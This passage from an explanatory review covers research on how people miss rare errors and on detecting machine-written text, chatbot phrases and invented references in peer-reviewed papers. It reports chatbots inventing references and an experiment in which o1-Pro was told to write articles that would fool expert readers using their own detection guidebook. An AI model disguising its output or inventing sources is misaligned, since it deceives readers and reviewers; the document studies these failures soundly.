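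Later email studies disagree on whether rarity affects phishing detection. In *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) used real emails and a larger set, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant differences in misses, criterion or sensitivity. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found that rarity affected sensitivity, which it seldom does in visual search. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance and were overconfident. People did better in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), where 30 participants judged 146 emails each. They missed 25.3% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones, a d′ of about 1.9.

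Differences in feedback may partly explain the mixed results. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts further when people learn after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start counting doubtful cases as examples of the rare category. Peer reviewers and programmers seldom learn right away what they missed, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect on them.

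On the other hand, real faults can be much rarer than the targets in most experiments, which usually appear 2% to 5% of the time. If each of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers cited 50 works, someone checking every reference would have come across one of the hundred false ones that GPTZero found about once in every 2,400 entries.

The vigilance decrement probably carries over less well to reading text. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, vigilance experiments use signals that soon vanish, whereas a medical image stays until the viewer moves on. A page of text stays too, so a tired reader can go back over it, but a reader who has not noticed a stray sentence has no reason to do so.

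### What helps

Mackworth found that shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback helped people keep up their performance. Airports rotate screeners for the same reason, and European rules normally limit them to 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images. But breaks don't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which appeared in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment even though participants could rest after every 200 displays.

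The effect also persisted despite warnings. The researchers had told participants that tools would often be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically. Researchers who study the effect write in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over it. Stronger incentives may work better than reminders, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect.

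In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback, inserted among the ordinary trials, raised detection. It also raised false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result with airport screeners, who were better at finding weapons in a set of bags that contained many of them. The improvement carried over to the next set, where weapons were rare again.

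Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, replicated the benefit of bursts with students who searched for a letter T among Ls, and found that scattering the extra targets through the task worked about as well. Airports already do this similarly, by projecting fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags. In a later experiment with two target letters, T and O, scattered practice targets raised the catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters that resembled the usual practice target, but did not examine more letters.

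When all the practice targets were one letter, people got no better at finding the other, so reviewers who practise on leftover chatbot phrases may become no better at finding invented references. Practice targets may also add little where two people already check each item. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Experiments have given mixed results on whether double checking itself reduces the low-prevalence effect.

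Changing the question was more successful. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether one was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. At an airport, this method alone would flag an object in every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned. The method might work better for bibliographies. A reviewer could pick the least plausible reference in each paper, then look it up in a database instead of relying on judgment for the second step.

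A second look can also help with simple lapses. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people searching for a T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible targets. These misses are largely random, in that someone who misses a letter once is no more likely than usual to miss it the next time. If the two looks were completely independent, the second would cut a 10% miss rate to 1%.

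Reviewers who look again with the same expectations may still miss something like the gorilla, so Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different goals, to whom the unexpected object would be relevant. They cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients.

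## Readers judging whether a machine wrote a text

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI published sample texts by GPT-2, an early language model. Sarah Constantin wrote in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) that they looked entirely normal on a skim, like a real press release, news story or fantasy novel, but closer reading turned up absurdities. In one sample, scientists named a population of unicorns after their distinctive horn, but the animals were four-horned in the next sentence. In another, the morning mist cleared and day turned to dusk. In a third, the size of a human brain was given as one and a half cubic centimetres.

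Some of Constantin's acquaintances found nothing odd in the samples even when they tried. Interest in the subject also mattered. Constantin found a sample about Spanish history, which she read with interest, obviously absurd, but she saw nothing wrong with one about video games, which she doesn't care about. She advises treating a passage you haven't understood as one you haven't read, instead of assuming that it makes sense and you missed something.

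This is one person's experience with samples that OpenAI had hand-picked. But psychologists have measured much the same lapse with sentences that people wrote.

### Moses on the ark

"How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated it, warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but people still answered this way 52.3% of the time.

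*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) tested whether people would read more carefully if mistakes cost them money. In one experiment, 315 students answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. Every question included the option "can't say", which the instructions explained was the right answer to an unanswerable question. Some students had no money at stake. Others gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12.

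Students with no money at stake answered 9.6 of the 20 faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, compared with 8.1 for those playing for 30 cents. If "can't say" counts as a flag, students caught 40% of the faulty questions without the money and 45% with it, and both groups wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones. Their d′ was about 1.0 without the money and 1.1 with it.

In another of their experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the questions for which people could later supply the right name. People still fell for 52% of the faulty ones, so ignorance explains little of the failure. The rarity of faulty questions can't explain it either, because half of the questions were faulty and the students knew that some would be.

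Whether readers notice a wrong word depends on how well it fits. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. One explanation is that readers check a sentence against memory only until enough of it matches. On this account, Moses passes the check because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure.

In 2002 Ferreira and colleagues proposed that people generally understand language only well enough for the task at hand. They pointed out that people who read "The dog was bitten by the man" often think the dog bit the man. In *Good enough processing* (2024), Frances reviewed 21 studies that tested this theory directly. In one, readers easily noticed the error when a record shop tried to sell more "letters", but had more trouble when a court gave a 10-year sentence to the victim. In another, people read ambiguous sentences faster than clear ones, apparently without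 settling what they meant, but only if they expected superficial questions afterwards. Frances considers the evidence for the theory mixed, partly because its supporters have not specified which shortcuts readers take.

Text that is easy to read seems to make the problem worse. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz) found that people fell for the Moses question less often when it was in a hard-to-read font. They also gave fewer right answers to a question with no error in it when it was in that font, so the difficulty may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

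Chatbots write fluently, and their mistakes usually suit the context. Even a reader who knows the field may accept an invented reference with a believable title, just as people asked how many animals Moses took on the ark often miss that it should be Noah. People do notice the error when the question names Nixon instead. Similarly, most people who read "Certainly, here is a possible introduction" in a paper should notice it, as most physicians noticed the *Doctor Who* line in a radiology report. When such a phrase reaches print, the most likely explanation is that the reviewers never really read it.

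### Guessing at GPT-3

Most experiments on machine-written text instead test whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote it. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 online workers each judge five texts (short stories, news articles or recipes). People had written half of the texts, and either GPT-2 or its much larger successor GPT-3 had written the rest. Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, which is no better than chance.

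In the GPT-3 groups, workers judged about two thirds of the texts to be human-written. Their explanations mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. Workers also contradicted one another, with some attributing grammatical mistakes to a crude machine and others to human error.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. The most effective, three practice texts with the answers explained, raised accuracy only to 55%. Judging by the published rates, people who had this training caught about 50% of the machine texts instead of 36%, but wrongly flagged 39% of the human ones instead of 35%. Their explanations mentioned content twice as often as before, so they had learned to look at it, but it still didn't help them much in telling machine texts from human ones.

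Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, had university students on an AI course play a detection game. Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. It began with human writing, and they had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for choosing that sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early. They chose the correct sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

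To check that players were paying attention, the researchers included passages that switched partway through to an unrelated news article. They expected the switch to be trivial to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points on these passages, compared with 2.08 for the game as a whole. The score may understate how many players noticed the switch, because anyone who stopped one sentence too early got no points, but it is still poor for people who were watching for a change of author.

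However, students in one class got better as they played. They had a detailed guide to the errors that language models make, and they earned extra credit according to their score. Students in another class, who had only basic instructions and earned credit just for taking part, did not improve. The experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive.

### The wrong clues

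*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) tested whether people can tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones, of the kind used on dating sites, in job applications and by Airbnb hosts. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged 7,600 self-descriptions. In the three main experiments, they identified the author correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each judgment whether they were right.

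They were not guessing at random, though, because they agreed with one another more often than chance would produce. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect AI with those that were really more common in AI profiles:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
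| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A human |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | AI | A human |
| First-person pronouns or talk of family | A human | Neither |

Readers gave too little weight even to the good clues. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be AI-written, but readers were only 8% more likely to judge them so. People gave more useful information when they weren't asked about AI. When the researchers asked a separate group of 1,300 people only whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, a simple rule based on the first two answers correctly identified whether the author was a person or an AI 58.8% of the time.

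People trying to detect lies, by contrast, mostly use the right cues and fail because those cues are weak. Using the wrong cues is also a problem because a machine can learn to supply them. Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles with features readers associate with people, and readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Researchers disagree about whether feedback helps people recognize AI-generated text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that it can, based on an experiment with 254 Czech speakers. They saw a human text and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had to say which was which. Seeing both texts may make the differences easier to learn, but a reviewer rarely has a human version for comparison.

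### People who write with chatbots

Most of these experiments used anyone willing to take part. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) instead looked for people who were good at the task. They paid freelancers $2 per article to read nonfiction, decide whether a person or an AI had written it, and explain why in a paragraph. The 300 articles, each under 1,000 words, were divided into five sets of 60. Half of each set came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and an AI wrote the other half to match their titles and subtitles.

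Five people read the first set, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four didn't use language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did nearly as well. Together, these five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. They had no training or feedback. The four non-experts were almost as confident as the experts, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with the experts' 4.39.

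The experts then read articles by a different company's model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and articles by o1-Pro, an OpenAI model released during the experiments. For the o1-Pro articles, Russell and colleagues asked the experts which clues they used, compiled the answers into a guidebook, and told the model to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it.

| Expert | AI articles caught, all sets | Human articles wrongly flagged, all sets | Disguised o1-Pro articles caught |
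|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an undisguised one by o1-Pro. Individual experts were less reliable: Expert 2 wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude set as machine-written, and Expert 1 wrongly flagged 23% of those in the disguised set. With error rates this high, it would be worrying to let either of them decide which students to accuse of using AI.

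The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, which came up in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. Other clues were predictable sentences (especially "not only ... but also" and lists of three), faultless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. Only Expert 1 noticed the repeated names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

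These clues can also mislead. People use "delve" and "crucial" too, and vocabulary appeared in 31% of the explanations for false alarms. Expert 3 thought that contractions and slang indicated a human writer. This worked well until o1-Pro began using them. Expert 3's catch rate then fell from 93% on the paraphrased set to 17%, and to zero once the articles were disguised. The majority stayed accurate because the others relied on different clues, although their confidence also fell.

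Five people are a small sample, and all the articles were polished American nonfiction. The experts mainly recognised a style, which has little to do with whether an article is true, whereas Constantin caught GPT-2 saying impossible things. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and it didn't seem to be an important clue for their readers.

### Has the advantage lasted?

Ordinary readers have not become better at recognizing machine writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news texts by 1,054 people, who could not distinguish human writing from that of any of six models, some of them small. Accuracy rose over a person's first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, but the average participant judged only two or three, so few people can have reached either point. People do no better in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party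 Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was which. Three AI systems, when given suitable instructions, passed for human at least half the time.

Expertise in a subject does not replace familiarity with chatbots when judging whether a machine wrote a text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on this task, describes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Experienced peer reviewers in orthopaedic surgery also had difficulty telling AI-written research abstracts from human ones, and running coaches had the same difficulty with training plans.

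*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) reports the best recent result for human readers. The study aimed to find the upper limit of human accuracy, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across 16 collections of text in nine languages. They found human writing more concrete, varied and sensitive to cultural nuance than machine writing. So some people could still do well on a much wider range of texts than American magazine articles.

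Nobody appears to have repeated the five-expert experiment with the models of late 2026, so it isn't clear whether the experts' advantage has lasted. Expert 3's collapse shows how quickly one new model can make a person's clues useless. But the new models' writing still has recognisable features. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That result doesn't show whether people can learn to see those features.

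AI models have become very good at recognizing AI text. In the 2025 experiments, Russell and colleagues gave the experts' guidebook to GPT-4o, which at best caught 78% of the AI articles overall and one of the 30 disguised ones. By the 2026 study, Claude Fable 5.2 could tell human from AI prose with 94% accuracy on a sample of 860 documents, and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. The models had more trouble when a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 classified 81% of those texts correctly.

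Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27. Paying five freelancers $2 each per article to check the same documents would cost $10,000. Anyone who only wants to know whether an AI wrote something now has little reason to ask a panel of people.

### When nobody has asked

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in who the readers were. Some people who work with machine writing constantly can recognise it, though most people can't. But in nearly all the experiments, including those with expert readers, participants were told to look for machine writing, and about half of the texts were machine-written. Reviewers seldom work under those conditions.

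Even if readers' accuracy stays the same, a smaller share of their flags is correct when AI articles are rare. Averaged over all five sets, the experts individually caught about 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If half of 1,000 articles were AI-written, 94% of the flags from a reader with those rates would be correct. If only ten were AI-written, the reader would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 55 human articles, so only one flag in seven would be correct. The majority vote looks much safer, with no false alarms in 150 human articles, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, the vote would wrongly flag about 20 human articles when only ten of the 1,000 were AI-written. The low-prevalence effect would probably lower the catch rate as well.

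A forced choice can also make people seem to have recognised something when there was nothing to recognise. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) required 251 judges to choose which of two opinion pieces a human had written, although both writers had used a chatbot and most writers in the study had copied its text almost word for word.

The best evidence on whether readers notice AI text without being asked to look for it comes from a real examination system. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted entirely AI-written answers in five undergraduate psychology modules at a British university. Of these answers, 94% went undetected, and on average they earned grades half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. Markers have more reason than most readers to be suspicious,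 since cheating is a familiar problem. Some may have had doubts but not pursued them, which would be a failure to act rather than a failure to notice.

In Zhu and Molnar's experiments with emails, frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. This gives little reason to expect that people with a lot of chatbot experience would notice machine writing without being told to look for it. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews by people who suspected, without being prompted, that an AI had written the book. Many of the reviews were of books on AI, whose readers may well use chatbots every day. The paper doesn't establish whether the reviewers were right.

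## Chatbot phrases and invented references in reviewed papers and court filings

Before publishing a paper, a journal or academic conference normally asks a few experts in the field to read it. These peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid, advise on whether the work is sound and worth publishing, and an editor or conference chair decides. A chatbot phrase in a published paper has therefore got past the authors, an editor, the reviewers and often a copy editor. Court filings, by contrast, are read by an opponent who would be glad to find something wrong.

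### The Academ-AI collection

The 500 papers described earlier come from Academ-AI, a public collection kept by Glynn, who works at a health sciences library in Kentucky. Glynn searched Google Scholar for chatbot phrases and also used a list kept by the website Retraction Watch, then read each result and discarded those where the context explained the phrase, as it might in an article about chatbots. Glynn excluded books and preprints (papers posted online without peer review). The first 500 that qualified were 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers.

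The most common signs, described earlier, were the chatbot's "I", mentions of its last knowledge update, and "Certainly, here is". Of the papers, 20.6% also contained advice to look for more recent or authoritative sources, 13.8% contained text addressing someone as "you", and 8.6% contained a statement that the text came from a language model. One medical case report, about a four-month-old girl with damaged blood vessels, broke off mid-sentence with "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information".

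Most of the journal articles came from small publishers. Only 13.1% appeared in journals owned by a major publisher, such as Elsevier or Springer, and 13.8% appeared in journals that had no confirmed serial number or used another journal's. Outside the major publishers, the median fee for publishing an article was $80. Some of these journals may do little reviewing, and if so, their articles are no evidence of how attentive reviewers are. The 20.8% of documents from major publishers are better evidence. They include most of the conference papers, chiefly from the engineering society IEEE.

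Glynn also found that the journals in the collection charged higher fees and had more citations than other journals in the same directories, and called it a paradox that better-paid journals make these mistakes. The journals' size may explain much of this. Among journals in the Scimago ranking, those in the collection published a median of 363 papers in 2023, compared with 42 for the rest. A journal that publishes over eight times as many papers has many more chances to let a bad one through, even if its editors are just as careful.

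Publishers had acted on only 15 of the 500 papers (3.0%). They retracted six, formally corrected five and edited five without a notice; one article was both formally corrected and edited without a notice. A journal in the Frontiers group was the quickest, taking three days to retract an article with an AI-generated image of a rat with anatomically impossible genitals.

Even the formal corrections often left the artifact in place. A review of a possible COVID-19 treatment contained the phrase "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023". The journal's erratum declared the use of AI but did not remove the phrase. Only one of the five formal corrections brought its article into line with the publisher's own rules on declaring AI, and the other four fell short even though someone had recognised the artifact.

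### From manuscript to retraction

The battery article whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic" had five authors. No space separated the colon after the chatbot's sentence from the first words about batteries. The Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published the article in its March 2024 volume and later printed the retraction notice there. Half of the retractions in Glynn's collection came within 50 days of publication.

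Before publication, a sentence like this normally goes through the authors, an editor, the reviewers and the production staff, then back to the authors, who approve the proofs. It is hard to believe that all of them read it and thought it belonged there.

The reviewers may not have seen the stray button label in *Toxins*, however. It came in with newly added text, and authors often add text after the reviewers have sent their comments. Reviewers may not get the revised manuscript, or may read only the replies to their comments. A published article doesn't show when each sentence was added, so a stray phrase is stronger evidence against the authors and the production staff than against the reviewers.

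### A hundred references from one conference

Invented references are easier to study than stray phrases because anyone can look them up. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes how the company GPTZero found the hundred false references that Ansari sorted. Its software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and flagged references it could not find online, and staff then judged whether an AI had probably produced each one. The hundred came from 53 papers, and some are obviously wrong.

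| Reference as printed | What GPTZero found |
|---|---|
| "John Doe and Jane Smith", on an AI agent that browses the web | The title belongs to a real paper by other people, and the identifier leads to a different article |
| "Nuo Lou and et al.", with the identifier "arXiv:2305.XXXX" | No such paper exists, and nobody filled in the last four digits |
| "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", on image generation | No such paper exists, and the link leads to an unrelated one |
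| Claudia Goldin, on occupational choices and the gender wage gap | Goldin is a famous economist but never wrote a paper with this title |
| "Why Physically-Based Rendering", in place of an author's name | The title is garbled too, though the journal and page numbers match a real article |

Ansari classed only the two "Firstname Lastname" references as placeholders, but at least six of the hundred references contain unfilled template text. Three others have an identifier ending in "XXXX", and another has the author "AnotherAuthor". Unfilled template text, the most conspicuous kind of artifact, was therefore about three times as common as Ansari's main categories show.

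One paper, on measuring uncertainty in language models, contains 13 of the hundred false references, including all three with "XXXX" identifiers. NeurIPS assigns each paper three to five reviewers. If 13 references in a list of 50 were false, a reviewer who looked up five at random would have about a 79% chance of picking at least one false reference.

GPTZero sells the software it used and promotes it in its report as the only tool of its kind. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that ICLR, another AI conference, hired GPTZero to check future submissions after the company found 50 false references in papers under review there. GPTZero therefore profits if conferences think they have a serious problem that reviewers can't solve. It says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references but gives no figure for false alarms.

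This is a reason to distrust the company's framing more than its list. Readers can confirm that a work by "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang" doesn't exist, but GPTZero's judgment that an AI invented it is harder to confirm. Ansari's analysis doesn't settle whether an AI did, because it relied on the company's notes.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that false references do not necessarily invalidate a paper. Authors might, for example, give a chatbot a partial description of a real work and ask it to format the reference. At least one of the hundred seems to fit this description. It appeared in a paper on automated scientific discovery, and after GPTZero published its list, the paper's authors said that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference. They supplied the right one, which had the same first author but a different title, a different identifier and mostly different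 co-authors. The source was real, but a reader could not have found it from the printed reference.

The board also said that in 2025 it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations (falsehoods invented by an AI), so the reviewers had at least a general warning.

### Why the counts differ

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) reported that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were likely false. That would be around 265 of the 5,290 accepted papers, five times as many as GPTZero listed, without counting papers that had only one. The researchers' program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for any it can't match. It counts a reference as false only if the work does not exist or the list of authors is substantially wrong, and ignores slips such as a wrong year.

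Part of the gap arises because GPTZero never claimed its list was complete. Its report mentions hundreds of false references and presents a hundred confirmed ones. GPTZero also tries to exclude errors a person might plausibly have made, while RefChecker's definition covers any reference that doesn't match a real work, whatever the cause.

Other researchers use narrower or broader definitions. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025, but compared only the titles. Its program treats a reference as valid if its title is at least about 90% similar to that of a real work, so it would accept the paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith", whose title is real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on computing education, found that most suspicious references were mismatched details,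 valid variants or ordinary irregularities rather than inventions.

| Source | Papers checked | What counts as a false reference | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Not found or only partly matched, and probably produced by AI | 1.1% with at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | About 5% with at least two |
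| Xu and colleagues | NeurIPS 2020–2025 | No work with a closely similar title | 1.51% with at least one |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | A computing education conference, 2026 | Contains fabricated information | 2.3% with at least one |

Small error rates in the checking programs could also matter, because each paper has so many references. If a program wrongly flagged 0.7% of sound references and every paper had 50, about 5% of papers would get at least two false flags by chance. RefChecker may be far more accurate than that. Xu and colleagues checked their own program's 2,530 flags by hand, confirmed 739 and rejected the rest, so it had wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of all references. At that rate, hardly any papers would get two false flags. But a program that compares author lists as well as titles has more chances to flag a sound reference by mistake.

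The counts differ more in level than in trend. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% of those from 2025. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites an increase from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies about 300 papers with false references at conferences on language technology and describes a sharp increase in 2025. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in four online collections and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Those collections contain many preprints, so reviewers never saw some of the invented references.

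### Only the survivors

These figures cover only false references that got through, so none of them is a catch rate. Reviewers may have caught many others, and the authors may then have corrected them or the conference may have rejected the paper. The same 53 papers could have got through whether reviewers caught most false references or very few.

NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its 21,575 submissions. If reviewers paid no attention to references, and papers with false ones were otherwise as good as the rest, about 216 submissions must have contained false references for 53 to be accepted. If reviewers instead noticed false references in nine out of ten affected papers and rejected all of those, about 2,160 submissions must have contained them, or one in ten. The published proceedings would look the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them whether reviewers caught 90% of the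 affected papers or none.

The reviewers also may not have seen all the false references. Russinovich and colleagues checked the final versions of papers, which authors submit after acceptance. Authors often add references at that stage, for example because a reviewer asked them to discuss earlier work. If they asked a chatbot for help, it may have invented a reference that no reviewer read.

GPTZero's earlier scan of ICLR avoids this problem because the papers were still under review. The company says it found more than 50 false references, each missed by three to five reviewers. Ansari notes that some of the papers had received scores of 8 out of 10. This shows that reviewers miss false references in the versions they are given, but GPTZero's list again leaves out any that they caught.

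### Errors planted on purpose

Medical journals have measured their reviewers' catch rates several times by planting errors in manuscripts, mostly flaws in the science.

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned reports. These commented on about two of the weaknesses on average, and none found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

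Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues ran a similar test the same year with an emergency medicine journal's reviewers, published as *Who reviews the reviewers?* They wrote a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors and got back 203 reviews. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors on average, while the few who recommended acceptance identified 17%. About two thirds of all reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

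The largest of these experiments also tested whether training helps. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training. All the reviewers received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors.

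| Test paper | Major errors found, out of nine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

Training had only a slight effect. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is one of the most serious errors a medical trial can have. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject a paper.

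Several reviewers should together catch more of a conference paper's errors than any one of them would alone. If each caught 29% of errors independently, three would together catch 64% and five would catch 82%. In practice they would probably catch less, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is often hard for the others too.

These catch rates may understate what reviewers notice. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the lesser ones, which could explain why some errors went unreported in rejected papers. The researchers also counted only the planted errors, so the experiments don't give a false alarm rate. Without one, we can't calculate the reviewers' sensitivity or tell whether those who found more errors were more perceptive or just more critical.

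The experiments probably overstate how often reviewers catch invented references. Reviewers generally see it as their job to judge whether a trial assigned its patients fairly, yet they report only about three in ten serious flaws of this kind. It would be surprising if they did as well with the bibliography. A conference could easily test this directly by putting an invented reference into some manuscripts, counting how many reviewers mention it, and removing it before publication.

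### Whose job is it?

Xu and colleagues asked researchers how they handle references. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected an invented one. Because the sample is small, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%. If 76.7% is right and reviewers are assigned at random, about 45% of papers with three reviewers would have nobody who checked thoroughly. The real number may be higher, since people tend to exaggerate how careful they are.

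Most of the researchers did not regard this as negligence. Of all 94 respondents, 91.5% said authors are mainly responsible for the accuracy of references, and 3.2% said reviewers are. When respondents came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% said they would ignore it or check it privately without reporting it. Even a reviewer who recognises an invented reference may therefore leave the next reader to discover it again.

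Reviewers were already missing wrong references before ChatGPT existed. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024. One wrong title, for a paper about making image classifiers more robust, appeared in 16 papers at three conferences. The researchers traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, a website many AI conferences use for peer review. Authors had pasted in the citation it produced, and evidently no reviewer had checked it against the cited paper.

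This makes it misleading to describe every invented reference as one that reviewers failed to see. Peer reviewers read a bibliography, if at all, to find out whether the authors know the relevant work. A reviewer might notice that an important paper is missing but never check whether the listed papers exist. In the past this was reasonable, because authors seldom had reason to invent a source and a wrong page number did little harm. Like the readers who overlook Moses in a question about Noah's ark, reviewers check references only as closely as their purpose seems to require.

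The NeurIPS instruction to flag hallucinations did make false references partly the reviewers' responsibility, but checking references takes time. If one reviewer per paper spent a minute on each of 40 references, checking the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 14,400 hours of unpaid work. Reviewers would also rarely find anything. Xu and colleagues confirmed about one invalid reference in every 3,000, so a reviewer would typically have to check 75 papers to find one. Rare targets and long stretches of finding nothing are conditions that make people miss things in laboratory studies.

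Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning papers with RefChecker at about four cents each in one conference-sized run, so scanning all the submissions would cost less than $900. Somebody would still have to check the flags, which can take more work than the scan. Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 people for about a month to check their 2,530 flags. A conference could reduce that work by sending each flag back to the authors, who should have a copy of the source. About 70% of the researchers surveyed strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit a paper, and only 3.2% opposed them.

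### Opponents who look things up

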